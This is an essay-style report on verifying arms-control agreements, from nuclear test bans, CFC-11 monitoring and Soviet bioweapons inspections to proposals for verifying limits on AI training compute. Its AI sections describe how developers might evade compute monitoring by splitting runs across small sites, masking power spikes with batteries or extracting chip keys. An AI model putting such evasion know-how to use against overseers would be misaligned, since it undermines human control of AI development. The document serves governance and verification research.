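Richards and Zavales argue that this was partly a failure of measurement. They find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as American officials had wanted in 1963. Seismologists had learned to compare the P-wave with slower waves that travel along the surface, which are much weaker for an explosion than for an earthquake with a similar P-wave. Increased funding also helped. An American panel of 1959, whose findings appear in the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*,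 looked for ways to improve detection without adding manned posts. It also recommended raising spending on seismology from $0.7 million a year to about $18 million, and the government largely did so. The negotiators of 1963 couldn't wait for the results of this research. They gave up on a complete ban partly because they disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and partly because of estimates that rested on a handful of explosions.

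### Muffled tests

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, suggested that a country could cheat on a test ban by exploding a bomb inside a large cavity. If the cavity were large enough, the surrounding rock would flex and spring back instead of breaking, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. Hans Bethe, who presented the theory with Latter, recalled that the Soviet delegates seemed "stunned". They asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

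Experiments with ordinary explosives soon showed that decoupling worked, though less well than Latter had calculated. The best test came in 1966, when the United States set off a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity and recorded a signal about 70 times weaker than normal. An earlier, easily detected nuclear explosion of about five kilotons had made the cavity. Digging a cavity in secret would be expensive. An earlier American plan allowed a year and $3.2 million for a cavity that would hold only a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting construction.

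A country could therefore muffle a nuclear test, but only at a low yield and after a large excavation that satellites or informants might notice. Whether such a test matters is a political question. Richards and Zavales think governments in 1958 failed to separate it from the technical question, because they asked scientists to decide both what a network could detect and how much detection was enough.

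### What the test-ban network detects now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests as well. It has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is running. Fifty main seismic stations send data continuously, and 120 others supply theirs on request. Other stations measure low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO announced in 2026 that the underwater part of the network had reached full coverage for the first time (*HA08 North repaired*).

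The test-ban treaty's organisation says its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026), a tenth of the five kilotons that the 1958 experts hoped for. It was responding to a US accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. US officials put the seismic magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. They also claimed that China had muffled the explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

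On 6 February 2026 the organisation said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that day. Eleven days later, as JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes, it added that they had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak for it to determine the cause. China denied the accusation, and Connecticut Public (2026) quotes an outside expert who could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

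The dispute is hard to settle because the same magnitude can fit very different yields. At magnitude 2.75, the Kazakhstan formula gives a yield of about five tonnes, no more than a modest blast with ordinary explosives. If a cavity had reduced the apparent yield seventyfold, the real one would have been almost 400 tonnes. Both figures are rough because the formula comes from a different site and much larger explosions. The United States is trying to improve its detection of muffled tests, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment for this purpose.

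### CFC-11 emissions that should not have existed

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere the gas breaks up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that governments later tightened, required worldwide production to end by 2010. Governments report their own production, and from 2006 the reported total was close to zero. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall at a gradually increasing rate.

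Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air samples from remote stations to show that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. The concentration fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017, when the air contained about 230 parts per trillion. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about 57.5 years, so natural processes should have removed about 4 parts per trillion a year (230 ÷ 57.5). Since the concentration fell by only 1, emissions must have been adding about 3 parts per trillion a year.

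With a fuller model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen from 54 ± 3 thousand tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67 ± 3 thousand in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes, or 25 ± 13 per cent. Winds carry the gas to the heights where sunlight destroys it, and more detailed simulations suggested that changes in these winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The difference in the gas's concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, which no simulation with constant emissions could reproduce.

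Leaks from old foam could explain the measurements only if their rate had doubled over 15 years, so new, unreported production was more likely. Samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave a clue to its location. After 2012, autumn air rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial gases, and researchers used wind records to trace it back to eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source using frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because too few stations were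 near other possible sources.

China inspected factories and announced stricter enforcement, although its inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the measurements implied. Global annual emissions then fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10 thousand tonnes, about the same as before the rise. Annual emissions from eastern China were 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. Scientists could therefore use the stations that had detected the breach to confirm that most of it had stopped, which they could not have done from China's inspection reports.

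The method was slow, though. The first paper appeared about five years after the rise began, and finding the region took another year. The method also measured leaks rather than production, which is what the treaty restricts. Much of the new gas is still inside foam, so estimates of unreported production between 2013 and 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

### Why biology leaves so little to measure

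A few dozen stations can monitor the world for nuclear tests or CFC-11 emissions, because seismic waves from an explosion reach all of them and winds mix the gas from every factory. A laboratory that edits embryos or makes a virus more transmissible normally releases no such signal. Its equipment fits into a few rooms and uses no more power than equipment for permitted work. A satellite might photograph the heavy ventilation on a high-containment building, but it couldn't have shown NIH whether a hybrid virus in Wuhan was growing ten times as fast as its parent.

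AI data centres are far easier to spot than laboratories. But their heat doesn't mix worldwide, so a few stations couldn't measure the total, and observers have to find each centre.

### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate a data center's computing power from public information. They start from news reports, building permits and company statements, then search satellite images for large buildings with cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the analysts can estimate the power supply from the size of the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from the power supply.

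At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implied almost the same figure. They think 80 per cent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistakes happen when they misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which led to an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

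The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May, satellite imagery showed cars outside and the coloured smears produced by spinning fan blades, so the analysts judged that the building was operating. By August they estimated that the whole site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, as powerful as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

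*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) casts doubt on whether satellites can tell AI data centres from ordinary ones. Epoch AI's work suggests that they often can, because AI chips need so much cooling. One part of the Horinger site lacks that cooling, and Epoch's analysts don't count it as AI capacity. But Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

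Besides satellite photographs, a government can use infrared images, which can show a building that stays at nearly the same temperature day and night because its chips run constantly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply specialised data-centre parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends monitoring electricity use, partly because governments could share that data more easily than secret intelligence. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar power lines, so unexplained power use is a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove a violation.

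### A training run in chips and megawatts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The number of chips is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

An H100 has roughly this peak speed with 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to allow for the other computing equipment, which brings the total to 39 megawatts. Cooling and other losses add 20 to 40 per cent, so the whole site would need 47 to 55 megawatts.

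The 40 per cent is realistic, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. However, Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's peak speed. At 40 per cent of that higher peak, 16,000 chips would be enough, but developers may not reach 40 per cent. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, which it trained largely with 8-bit numbers, work out at about 17 per cent of the higher peak, and at that rate the run would take 38,000 chips. So 32,000 is still a reasonable estimate for H100s.

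The electrical power needed for a given amount of computing depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives that site the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 840 per megawatt. Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 480 per megawatt. The same training run would therefore take about 38 megawatts of equipment at Omaha and 67 at Horinger, and an observer who guessed the wrong chip would badly misjudge a site's computing power.

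A run of this size is no longer large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has computing power equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, and at the same efficiency it could do 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days. Satellites can give a year or more of warning that someone is building such a data centre, but once it is running they can't show that it has started a particular job.

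Better training methods shrink the trace further. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same capability after two years with a ninth of the chips, about 3,600, in a site drawing 5 or 6 megawatts. Researchers who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 estimated that efficiency grew slightly less than threefold a year, with a plausible range of about two to five. After two years, the developer would need 8,000 chips at the low end of that range and 1,300 at the high end. Chips are also improving. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months while the record for power has doubled every ten, so computing per watt roughly doubles in two years. Together, the two trends would cut the computing equipment's power draw from 39 megawatts to about 2 in two years.

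Frontier companies use these savings to train stronger models, so their data centres keep growing. Outside measurement is therefore fairly good at showing who could train the most powerful models, but it gets steadily worse at showing who could copy a model from two years ago.

### Accounting for every chip

Inspectors could also try to count chips from the factory onwards, since few companies make them. The total sold should match the total in known data centres, just as the CFC-11 in the air should have matched what governments reported. A gap could reveal a secret training run if the count were accurate enough.

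Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, but analysts working from public sources easily miss sites under 100 megawatts. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If 20 gigawatts of that powered computing equipment at 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the world would have about 16 million H100-equivalents. The 32,000 in the example would be 0.2 per cent of that total, far too few to show up in a public estimate.

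Manufacturers' records are much more precise, but they stop being useful when a buyer resells the chips to a smuggler. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, but 10,000 would not be enough for one.

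China's total domestic chip production is easier to estimate, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a specialised part that China can't yet make in large amounts. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That makes a secret Chinese build-up on the scale of the American industry very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a hidden cluster of 32,000 chips. Legal exports would at least leave sales records. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

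### Training, serving customers and small experiments

Even a complete map of data centres wouldn't show what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the fans on the roof run in both cases. Outsiders often can't tell which company is using the chips either, because AI developers rent computing power under secret contracts. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

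Electricity records might help a little in detecting training runs. During a training run, thousands of chips pause and restart together, and Meta reported that this could make a data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts. When the chips are serving customers, power use rises and falls more smoothly over the day. A grid operator could perhaps tell the two apart, but a developer could hide the jumps with batteries. Reinforcement learning is also harder to identify, because much of it uses power in the same way as serving customers.

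A developer could also divide the work among several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each would need about 5 megawatts per site, well below the size that Epoch AI's analysts can reliably find. Passing data between sites slows training, but developers are getting better at it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that, in the extreme case, training a model across thousands of consumer devices would defeat any system that monitors only AI chips.

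Small experiments are even harder to see. A team testing a new training method on 500 H100s would use less than a megawatt, about as much as a large office building. If the method doubled training efficiency, satellite images would not show the change, and outsiders who judged the company's progress by its chips would underestimate it by half.

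## Inspecting sites: weapons treaties and data centres

Satellites can find a large data centre, but inspectors have to go inside to learn what its chips are doing. Governments have been letting foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings, and sometimes refusing them, for half a century. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Syria hid weapons for more than ten years even from the inspectors who work under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

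### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It bans developing, producing and storing germs as weapons. Members may still grow dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so whether a fermenter is legal depends on what its owner means to do with the contents. Members did not have to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

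In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation that hid weapons work. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites. One of its aims was to use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous and resistant to antibiotics. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union had launched a weapons programme using recombinant DNA, code-named FERMENT, before the Asilomar conference of February 1975. In 1980 the Soviet Union, already in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, joined the other members in formally agreeing that the ban covered weapons made with recombinant DNA.

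Western governments knew little about any of this, partly because they had stopped looking. Davis writes that after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, these governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and their experts retired or moved to other work.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance workers at Compound 19, a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores escaped and at least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how slowly the Americans found out. The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany. As more details emerged, analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring. They found evidence that had been in American files for months without anyone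 knowing to look for it: roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. This was believable because anthrax was common in the area's livestock and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, which he found unconvincing. In 1988, after Soviet scientists had presented autopsy data in the United States, he called the meat story "completely plausible". He could not check the story on site because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners.

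Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted the truth in 1992 as president of Russia. Meselson then led a team to the city. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), established that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

Even this did not prove a violation. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram of spores had escaped. That amount might have come from research on defences against anthrax, which the convention allows. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped, which would point to a weapons factory.

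### Defectors and visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes the memos that Soviet officials wrote to one another afterwards. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested giving the Americans some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the ministry backed down. In May, after the American and British ambassadors protested, a senior official sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." A leader's personal assurance is weak evidence of compliance, even when the leader believes it, because officials may have misled the leader.

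Gorbachev agreed to let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes, and the visits took place in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all of them, describes them in *Verification Yearbook 2002* (2002). The two sides spent so long negotiating the conditions that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk the hosts used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted they worked on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

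The visitors could tell these stories were false largely because Pasechnik had told them what the institutes did. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part on the Soviet side, later defected to the United States and confirmed the deception.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit their non-military biological sites at 24 hours' notice. The Western teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Two of these shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up a visit to another site. The teams still found aerosol test chambers, production equipment in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. Kelly concluded that the visits confirmed the intelligence but provided no "smoking gun". No team ever entered the army's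 institutes, which CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk.

Russia had also insisted on return visits. When Russian inspectors asked to see two of Pfizer's American sites, the drug company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene.

### Why the protocol failed

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), which the American negotiator Donald Mahley read to the other delegations, gives the reasons. Almost any biological laboratory of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work, whereas only a limited number of factories make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment,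 so failing to declare one is suspicious in itself. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potential biological sites. Inspectors could visit only a small, rather arbitrary selection, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not give reliable answers and would endanger commercial and military secrets.

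Mahley's point about numbers is hard to answer, but the Arms Control Association argued that he was holding the protocol to the wrong standard. The US government called a treaty verifiable only if a violation could be detected with high confidence before it became a military threat. The protocol's supporters had never promised that much. A right to visit laboratories and ask questions might still have made cheating harder.

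The United States was also hiding three biodefence projects, including a mock germ factory, which it had left out of its voluntary annual declarations. The New York Times revealed them six weeks later. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the rejection too. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway, because some other countries wanted to weaken the convention. The convention still has no inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) think it will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they don't expect them soon.

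### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members declare their weapons, their weapons factories and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit the declared sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. The United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last remaining declared one, in July 2023.

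Under a procedure called managed access, the host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, or let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make a reasonable effort to answer their questions some other way. Russia used similar rules during the biological visits, and Kelly thinks they failed there because the method needs a cooperative host, without which every covered machine makes the inspectors more suspicious.

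Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The host can't refuse, but it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. No government has ever used this right. If the inspectors found nothing, the accusing government would look foolish, might have exposed a spy, and could expect a challenge in return.

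Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared 26 sites. It handed over its declared chemicals by 2014, but the inspectors soon found gaps in its account. OPCW (2025) reported that it had raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven. The rest involved large quantities of chemicals and munitions that Syria might never have declared. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for repeatedly using poison gas, but this did not give inspectors access to the hidden sites.

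The sites opened after President Assad lost power in December 2024. *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected sites besides the declared ones. In 2025 its teams visited 19 sites, 15 of them suspected and undeclared, according to Arab News. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Years of inspections had already established that Syria's declaration was wrong, but finding the weapons required a change of government. Syria regained its vote in July, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Naharnet, 2026).

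### The chance of visiting an offender

Suppose a country declares 100 sites, five of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

So inspectors have about a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one offender. If only one site is breaking the rules, the chance is 20 per cent. If that site is undeclared, the chance is zero, however many declared sites they visit.

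Inspectors may also visit an offender without noticing the violation. If they notice it only half the time, as they might when the host has a good cover story, the chance of catching at least one offender falls from 68 per cent to about 41 per cent. Repeating the inspections with a fresh random sample of 20 sites each year gives a 67 per cent chance of reaching a single offender within five years (1 − 0.8⁵), but only if the violation lasts that long, and a large AI training run may take three months.

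Inspectors improve these odds by targeting particular sites. The visitors to Biopreparat went where Pasechnik had worked or knew the staff, and the teams in Syria spent most of their visits on suspected sites. Both groups needed information from someone other than the host to choose where to go.

### Why arms control is rare

Negotiators who want better odds can ask for more visits and fuller access, but this makes agreement harder. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country being monitored. An inspector who confirms that a country has only 50 missiles may also learn where they are, and an enemy with that knowledge could destroy them in a surprise attack. Often no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, so there is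 no deal and both sides keep building weapons, even though both would be better off with a limit. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the attempts to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because an inspector with full access could copy a finished AI model, whereas a missile inspector can't carry away a missile. The training code might be just as valuable to a competitor. A detailed plan of a data centre would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage it.

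Much of what an inspector needs to know about a training run is less sensitive than the run itself. Knowing how many operations it used, for example, would be little help in copying the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements on AI credible without exposing sensitive information. Whether they can depends on how well someone can design equipment that releases only the information inspectors need.

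### Finding and counting the chips

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* they ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars, and they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Their estimates of readiness date from November 2024:

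| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under a year | Depends on an honest first declaration |
| Inspectors counting chips on site | Under a year | Needs foreign access, and doesn't show what the chips do |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Another device could impersonate a chip |
| Re-running a sample of declared jobs | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Requires access to secret code |
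| Slow connections between groups of chips | Possible with slightly modified equipment | New training methods may need less communication |
| A secure processor beside each chip | 1 to 2 years to develop, and about another to install | Both sides must trust the device |

The process starts with declarations, as it does for chemical weapons. Each government lists its AI data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Sampling chips works much better than sampling sites. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 100 elsewhere, an inspector who asks to see 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is missing. Cameras and guarded gates can then show whether chips leave between visits. The Americans and Soviets similarly watched the gates of each other's missile factories from 1988.

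Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is easier than searching for secret buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. By Mahley's test, AI hardware is therefore closer to chemistry than to biology. Chips already sold are harder to track, because there were millions of them by 2024 and nobody had kept a central record. A country could leave some off its first list, as Syria did with its bombs.

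A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make a different device reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could prevent a determined government from extracting their keys.

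### Checking what the chips are running

Inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether a site is running a forbidden training run or a customer service system, so the next step is to account for each chip's time. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95 per cent of them, 360,000 are left. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a chip could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in that time, and an operator who used all the unverified hours for one secret project would pass 10²⁴ within two months. Inspectors would need to verify a larger share of the hours to enforce a limit of 10²⁴, but the same gap would hardly matter for a limit of 10²⁶.

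Inspectors can verify an entry by repeating part of the job and checking whether they get the same result. Finding a place to do this is difficult because the job includes the developer's code and perhaps its model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a special data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which they admit is "a tall order".

Inspectors could avoid reading the code by measuring something cruder, such as how much electricity the chips draw, but an operator might disguise training by making it slightly less efficient. Scher and Thiergart think the method would be more reliable if an inspector could see the code once, record the power pattern of an approved job, and then watch for changes.

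They find a limit on communication more promising. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging their adjustments to it, whereas a system that answers questions sends out only text. If inspectors divided a data centre into groups of 128 chips and allowed each group 10 megabytes a second to the outside, one full exchange for a model with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each would be 400 gigabytes and take 11 hours. The same connection could carry more than two million words of text a second. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras to watch them, without seeing any code. But the limit would hinder permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as making video, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

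Engineers have started to build some of this equipment. Amodo, a British hardware firm, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm attaches taps to the network cables to record what goes in and out, so that a verifier can later repeat some of the computation and compare the results with the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a method to make such records for a whole cluster. The method provides evidence only about chips with taps installed and does not address undeclared chips.

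A related design, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, works with existing chips and lets no confidential data leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how the design avoids the need for hardware that both governments trust. Each component's work is checked by repeating the calculation elsewhere, except for a few simple analog parts that anyone can inspect. Guards and inspectors still have to make sure that nobody has rewired the system. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, so these prototypes are far from covering a data centre with 100,000.

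AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for new devices. Inspectors could work beside company staff, question them, and use AI agents to search company records for violations. They would be much like the embedded evaluators already at Anthropic, and the arrangement would probably work well within one country or among allies. Between the United States and China, it would face Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors with that much access would see nearly everything worth stealing.

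### Hardware that enforces limits

The checks so far detect violations after they have begun, but hardware could prevent some of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips so that only an approved number can work together. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that need a regulator's licence and stop working when it expires.

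One way to add such controls to existing chips is to put a small secure processor next to each one and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could log the chip's work or limit which other chips it communicates with, and regulators could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. Building the controls into new chips would take longer, perhaps three to five years.

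A country that installs these devices has to believe that they contain no hidden way for a foreign power to spy on its chips or switch them off. China could reasonably suspect this of an American device, and the United States could suspect it of a Chinese one. The two governments could design and test a device together, but that would take time, and a device that neither side could tamper with would also be hard to repair.

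### A draft agreement

Scher and three colleagues put many of these checks into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, which goes much further than the pace limits AI companies have proposed. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. Its main rules depend on the size of the training run:

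| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The upper threshold is strict enough that it would have made DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, illegal. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some unapproved training but couldn't quickly break the main ban.

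That margin shrinks as training methods improve, so the draft also restricts research into better methods. This restriction is the hardest part of the draft to verify, because the evidence would come from interviews and whistleblowers rather than from chips. Like biology as Mahley described it, the research could happen in a great many places and would be hard to distinguish from permitted work.

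The draft treaty allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. If AI is as dangerous as Scher and his colleagues believe, governments might use such inspections more readily than they have for chemical weapons, but they would face the same embarrassment and fear of retaliation. Scher and his colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the treaty, that secrets might leak, and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

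### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The talks are meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the quoted passages contain no limit on AI development, no duty to declare data centres and no inspections. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement called it AI.

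Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

The incident channel could be useful after an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, when both governments might want to know quickly that it was not an attack. It is much less useful for checking a slowdown, because an American official who suspected a secret training run could ask about it but would have no right to see the data centre. In 1990 Baker twice handed Shevardnadze a paper on American concerns about biological weapons and got a denial, whereas Western governments learned far more from one defector.

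## Detection in time and the end of a pause

Vladimir Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat about fifteen years after Soviet leaders had set it up, too late to prevent the work it had already done. Verification has to detect a breach while the other parties can still respond, because evidence is of little use after that. A party can also resume work without cheating, by letting its promise expire or publicly withdrawing it. The nuclear test pause of 1958 ended in roughly that way.

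### The nuclear test pause, 1958–61

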